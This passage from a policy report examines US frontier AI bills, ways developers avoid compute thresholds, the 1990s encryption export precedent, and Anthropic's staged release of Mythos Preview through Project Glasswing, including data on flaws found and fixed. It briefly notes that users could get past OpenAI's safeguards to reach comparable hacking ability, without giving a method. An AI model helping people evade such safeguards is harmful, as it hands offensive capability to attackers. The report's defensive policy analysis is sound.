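Congress has not passed a comparable law. In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes duties that grow with the developer:

- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would publish a report on each new model and disclose serious incidents.
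- Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit.
- Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have a licensed outside organisation continuously assess their handling of catastrophic risk.

The July version would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the developer could challenge it in court. Officials could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, even though the threshold would have to fall to keep covering the same ability as training became more efficient. The definition of catastrophic risk counted help with weapons only if it was "not otherwise publicly available",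 so a developer could argue that a Chinese open-weight model already offered the same help.

Trahan has since revised the bill. The July version would have overridden state laws on the same subjects, but the revision would override only weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that the revision also adds disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte has not signed on.

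Two stronger proposals followed, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares with the revised FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet federal safety standards. It would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. The emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect after 18 months. If efficiency triples each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls to about a fifth in that time.

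| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Can officials stop development or release? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No |
| EU AI Act | In force | Yes, release in the EU |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, under revision | Yes, in an emergency |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Yes, by refusing approval for release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Yes, both |

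The bills expire with the current Congress in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry. Overriding a veto would take about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate, based on Lau and colleagues' count of seats.

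Definitions in other bills determine which developers are exempt. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Department order a shutdown, but only of a system that earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A company that gives away its weights might earn nothing from them and so be exempt. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has the harshest penalties for individuals. It would pause training above 10²⁵ operations and threaten people who recklessly break certain provisions with up to 20 years in prison, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

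### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to apply to large developers as organisations. In their example, a company would be regulated if it spent more than $1 billion in a year on AI research and development. Legislators already regulate banks and insurers in a similar way, because those companies' products change quickly and the danger depends on how the whole firm behaves.

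One practical argument for basing rules on a company's spending is that officials can check it more easily than the compute behind a model. It is unclear, for example, whether the compute total should include failed runs or the computing used to produce synthetic training data. A rule triggered by dangerous capabilities would be worse, since a developer could avoid it by not testing for them.

A foreign government might steal a valuable training method, or place an agent on a developer's staff, without touching any regulated model. A rule that applies to the developer itself can require it to guard its methods and vet its employees. These duties would help prevent states from copying American work, which testing the finished model would not do.

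A spending test deliberately exempts startups, but a small team can still publish a capable model. Adding a revenue test would let some well-funded developers avoid the heavier duties too. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, which has no revenue. Legislators could fix this second gap by testing spending alone, as Ball and Ramakrishnan do. Covering small publishers, however, would mean giving up the exemption that keeps the regulatory burden low.

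### How developers can avoid a domestic rule

Most evidence on avoidance comes from individual cases, so it is hard to estimate how often each method is used. Companies do respond to thresholds in other fields. Nvidia designed chips to fit just inside the export limits, and French firms cluster at 49 employees because many labour rules begin at 50. There is no well-documented case of a developer shrinking a model to avoid a safety law, but current American laws place too small a burden on large developers to make that worthwhile.

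Developers also end up below thresholds without trying. DeepSeek's V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual rule of thumb gives

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

DeepSeek-V3's training compute was a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. V3 was close to the best models of its time, so either threshold would have missed one of the most important open releases even if DeepSeek had been American.

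Developers threaten to move abroad more often than they actually move. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in May 2023 that the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but withdrew the remark within days. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all remain American almost a year after California's SB 53 took effect, though this is weak evidence because the law's requirements are light. Smaller companies move more easily. Manus, a Chinese startup that builds AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 after American limits on investment in Chinese AI complicated its funding.

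Developers also can't escape a law that covers sales by moving abroad. The EU's rules apply to any developer that offers a model there, wherever it is based. Binance left China in 2017 and for years claimed to have no headquarters, yet in 2023 it pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion, largely because it had served American customers. This kind of law works on companies that want access to the market, but it does little to constrain a developer that posts weights online for free.

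Using foreign open-weight models is by far the most common of the four. Chinese companies' models received two-thirds of OpenRouter's traffic in June. This is poor evidence of deliberate avoidance, since price probably explains most of it, but it does show that avoidance would take little effort, because many developers already use Chinese models.

Pooling scattered computers is still a small-scale method. In 2024 the American startup Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using machines on three continents. That took about 6 × 10²² operations, or less than a thousandth of California's threshold. The company specializes in pooling, but for a much stronger model in 2025 it took the more practical route of adapting an open-weight model from China's Z.ai, using 512 chips in a single cluster.

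### The precedent of cryptography

The United States has tried before to restrict software that anyone could copy. Until 1996 it classed strong encryption as a munition, and exporters needed a State Department licence. Officials treated posting code on the internet as exporting it. Companies could easily export only products with short keys, usually 40 bits.

Cheaper computing also weakened that threshold. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, found one in three and a half hours with about 250 university computers. Each additional bit doubles the work, so a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as much work to find. In 1998 a machine that cost less than $250,000 found one in under three days. Meanwhile, foreign companies sold encryption products that American companies could not. A George Washington University survey counted 805 encryption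 products from 35 other countries in 1999.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the licensing rules in court in 1995 after the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal court held that source code is speech. In May 1999 an appeals panel agreed, by two votes to one, that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, a ban on speech before it occurs. The judges objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, faced no firm deadline and did not have to defend their refusals in court.

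The case is a weaker precedent than its reputation suggests. The appeals court withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000 and the rehearing never took place. Other appeals courts agreed that the First Amendment protects code, but they let the government regulate what code does. In 2001, one of them upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs.

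AI weights spread like encryption software, because they cost almost nothing to copy and foreign developers publish them. But they have a weaker claim to be speech. The *Bernstein* panel stressed that programmers read source code and use it to exchange ideas, and nobody can read a trillion weights that way. A scientific paper explaining how to train a model would have a much stronger claim. A well-drafted law could also meet the panel's objections. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, for example, set time limits on emergency orders, required officials to justify them and allowed appeals.

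Training costs are the largest practical difference between frontier AI and encryption software. Bernstein could write Snuffle alone, but a frontier model needs thousands of chips and many staff. The US government can therefore identify the few American companies able to train one and impose duties on them before they have anything to publish. Falling costs weaken that advantage each year, and it disappears for any model whose weights are already public.

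### What enforcement against researchers would require

Restricting finished models would still leave people free to invent cheaper ways of building them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could enforce an international ban on some of that research. A country that imposed such a ban alone would need many of the same methods to enforce it on its own researchers.

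Early research is hard to detect because it uses little computing power. According to an analysis Scher cites, developers needed fewer than eight H100 chips for about half of the methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and testing them at scale takes enough chips to attract attention. The research also requires rare skills, and Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people can help advance the frontier.

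Scher lists 28 possible measures, some of them far more intrusive than anything in the bills before Congress. Whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would probably be the best ways to find secret projects. Rewards for whistleblowers could follow the model of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. At known companies, software could review code and requests sent to models. Other options include search warrants, sting operations, lie detectors, monitored work computers and official review of papers before publication.

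A ban could work without catching everyone. Scher guesses that research effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, because most people and investors obey the law. This speculative figure assumes that other countries take part. If one country acted alone, some researchers would emigrate and the rest of the world would keep publishing. Enforcement also becomes harder as AI takes over more research, because a secret project would then need chips but few experts who might reveal it.

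### Liberty, competition and defence

Monitoring researchers would mostly burden innocent people. Suppose inspectors screen 30,000 researchers, 1 per cent of whom are breaking the rules, with a method that is right 90 per cent of the time. They would flag 270 offenders and 2,970 innocent people. Scher warns that governments could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Whistleblower programmes carry much less of that risk, so they are a better first step than monitoring every researcher's computer.

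How much regulation harms competition depends on which developers the law covers. A company with billions in revenue can afford audits and evaluators, but requiring them could keep a startup out of the market. High spending thresholds avoid this but exempt small developers. Stricter rules could also help foreign rivals. Anthropic's Dario Amodei supports a power to block unsafe models but rejects a pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports.

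Restrictions on technology can weaken defences long after they end. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could make many websites fall back on the weak encryption keys that US export rules had imposed in the 1990s, because the software still supported them. A ban on American open-weight models would also weaken defences, because some defenders would lose their tools while attackers could still download Chinese models.

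These burdens are easiest to justify for the largest developers. A duty to protect weights and methods applies to a handful of companies and takes little from the public. It addresses theft by states, which remains harmful as long as the stolen model is more capable than any open foreign model. A ban on publishing weights is worth considering when a model has a dangerous ability that no published model offers, and the ban should lapse once a foreign developer publishes an equivalent model. Restrictions on individuals are hard to justify unless the major AI powers adopt the same ones, because a government would have to monitor thousands of its own researchers to suppress methods that anyone could read about in a foreign paper.

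## Staged release: whether defenders use the time gained

Delaying the spread of a capability is useful only if defenders use the time to prepare. A staged release gives some defenders the new model early, so they can look for weaknesses before attackers get anything comparable.

### What defenders could do with the time

Toner values the adaptation buffer because people can learn from a frontier model what attackers will soon be able to do. Governments could use the time to prepare power and water companies for those attacks, build the best models into defensive software, and plan how the economy would recover. Toner suggests that developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide availability and by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier, for example by running trials to measure how much current models help people make biological weapons.

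Toner admits that the buffer may still be too short. Someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave defenders almost no warning.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, offer a framework for deciding what to do with the time. They define adaptation as reducing the harm to expect from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. Staged release is not adaptation in this sense, because it changes who has the capability. Adaptation works at three later points:

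- **Avoidance** makes harmful use harder or more costly, for instance through a credible threat of prosecution.
- **Defence** makes an attempt less likely to succeed, for instance by training staff to recognise fraudulent emails.
- **Remedy** limits the damage from a successful attack, for instance through backup systems and plans for rapid repair.

In simplified form, the three points correspond to the factors in a product:

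expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × damage per success

Halving each of the three factors would cut the expected harm to an eighth, regardless of who has the model. Fixing software flaws, which was the purpose of the largest staged release so far, mainly lowers an attack's chance of success.

### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public, because it could find unknown software flaws and write working attacks without human help. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair important software first. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among them. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 150 more organisations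 in over 15 countries joined in June, including providers of power, water and healthcare.

The partners quickly found flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports more than 10,000 of high or critical severity by 22 May. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 flaws of all kinds in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic gives no total for how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed.

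The head start over other closed models was short. On 30 April, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (Axios, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview. Willison (2026) noted that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos, was already on general release. Anyone who could get past OpenAI's safeguards therefore had a comparable model within 23 days of Anthropic's announcement, although OpenAI could still refuse requests and ban users.

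Open-weight models took longer. Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot published in the summer, was still far behind the strongest closed models in the joint British and American hacking tests. By October, open-weight models were 6–7 months behind on hacking, which puts them level with the frontier in March or April. Mythos Preview appeared in the middle of that period and was a large jump, so it is unclear from this estimate whether they had caught up with it.

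Meanwhile, Anthropic found ways to help more defenders without giving them the unrestricted model. Fable 5, released in June and briefly withdrawn under the June order, blocked hacking work that could serve either attack or defence. From August, business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their own code. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that these customers receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but can't give the model their own instructions. The service could reach thousands of organisations that Anthropic has no time to vet individually, but a customer could still misuse a list of flaws in code that others also run.

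### Flaws found, fixed and installed

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a fix and users install it. Anthropic publishes running totals for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. The May figures below come from Anthropic's first update and from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). The November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

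| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Fix installed by most users | Unknown | Unknown |

By November, maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws reported to them, up from one in sixteen in May. But the number waiting for a fix had tripled. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

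Some of the reports in the backlog describe no real flaw. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) says that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, had assessed 34 of his 45 reports by early November and found that 19 described no vulnerability. If all the unchecked reports were that unreliable, maintainers would have fixed about a fifth of the genuine flaws. The outside firms that check findings for Anthropic confirmed 94 per cent of those they reviewed, but they had reviewed only 6,376.

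Critics doubt the totals as well as the fixes. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security specialist Schneier (2026) complained in June that Anthropic expected outsiders to trust it. Anthropic publishes a ledger with a coded fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, so that people can later check the details against it. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes in that ledger, 15 more than in September. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic's own total rose by 208 from the 421 that VulnCheck recorded then. The ledger is probably out of date, since Anthropic updates it in occasional batches, but the difference remains unexplained.

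VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the number would also be this low if maintainers fixed the flaws before attackers found them. Nobody can observe the attacks that would have happened without Glasswing, so the low number supports neither explanation. Someone had fixed 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them, which shows that other people were finding some of the same flaws.

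### Comparing the lag with the time a fix takes

A staged release protects users from a particular flaw if they install the fix before attackers get a model that can find it. The time to spare is

spare time = lag − (wait for a report + time to write the fix + time to install it)

In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind on hacking. Anthropic says maintainers take two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw. Infosecurity Magazine reported an October finding by the ratings company Moody's that organisations typically take three months to patch flaws that attackers are already exploiting. If flaws are reported immediately, fixing and patching them takes about three and a half months in total, which leaves defenders two weeks to three and a half months to spare.

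The wait for a report can use up all of that time. In the seven months after the April launch, the outside firms reviewed roughly 900 findings a month. About 28,000 others had been neither reviewed nor sent directly to maintainers. At that pace, reviewing them would take two and a half years. Anthropic can put the worst flaws first, so the average wait matters less, but most of the findings will still be unreviewed when open-weight models can find the same flaws.

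Many organisations also take longer to install fixes than a typical figure suggests. SecureWorld's *Corporate Perimeter Hygiene Lags Behind AI Threats, Report Shows* cites Moody's data on flaws that attackers were known to be using. In any given month, close to 40 per cent of organisations had left at least one such flaw unpatched for more than 45 days. Warnings had been published about these flaws, so organisations may take longer to fix the less urgent ones that Mythos finds.

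Publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can study it to learn what was wrong. That is easier than finding the flaw without the fix, so a weaker model may be enough. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) reports that one attacker built a working exploit nine hours after a critical flaw was disclosed. GLM-5.3 did something similar with Firefox fixes in October. Weaker models' lag behind the frontier then offers little protection to users who install fixes late.

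### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Defenders had far less time in October, when security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 per cent of websites. News of the flaws leaked before the fixes were ready. The Next Web reported that PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026) says that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

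Within days, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, SC Media UK reported on 26 October. Nobody had reported mass exploitation by then.

This is better evidence of defenders' speed than the Glasswing totals, because the danger was public and website owners knew they had to act. They could also protect themselves before a fix existed by taking services offline. A large news organisation has staff who can do that overnight, but a small charity with an old website may not. Five days without a mass attack is too short a period to show that the defence worked. Attackers can return months later to systems nobody updated, and a break-in may go unnoticed for a long time.

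### Resilience before restriction

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments should invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from attacks, before they restrict access to models. They point to fuzzers, programs that test software automatically with huge numbers of inputs. Anyone can download a fuzzer, and for years these programs have found flaws on a scale no person can match. Defenders still gained more from fuzzers than attackers did, partly because defenders had deeper access to their own systems.

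They expect the change to cause some harm. In the internet's early years, teenagers brought down major shopping and search sites. To limit similar attacks, they want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, and rewards for people who report flaws. They call Glasswing important but insufficient, and accept that early access can give defenders useful time. Their disagreement with supporters of staged release is therefore mostly about priorities. They worry that governments will choose restriction because the executive can impose it alone, whereas resilience requires money from legislators and cooperation among many agencies.

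The Glasswing figures support their view that maintainers lacked time to assess and fix flaws. A longer delay would have helped little without more people to do that work. The $35 million in AI credits that Anthropic offered for open-source security in August may help maintainers write fixes, but someone still has to review them. The figures also support the staged release itself. If Anthropic had published the weights in April, attackers could have searched for the same flaws before maintainers had fixed any of them.

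The next buffer has also begun before defenders have finished using this one. On 1 December, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models, tested with their safeguards off, broke into a much better protected simulated network in every completed run. If open-weight models stay six or seven months behind, they could do the same in the first half of 2027.

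Some defences take longer to build than any of these delays. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) suggests that a few weeks may have been enough for companies such as Mozilla to patch their software, but that vaccines, disease monitoring and stockpiles of protective equipment take much longer. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines, developed at record speed, took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation. That is longer than the current lag on hacking, though the lag on biological skills may differ.

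This is an objection to relying on short delays, but it isn't by itself a reason for long restrictions. Leicht and Phillips-Robins want governments to begin building biological defences before the dangerous models exist, and Kapoor and Narayanan also want them to start now, with measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. Early forecasts matter more here than staged release because a stockpile takes time to build, and a government that waits for a developer to announce a dangerous model may still be buying equipment when someone publishes an equivalent.
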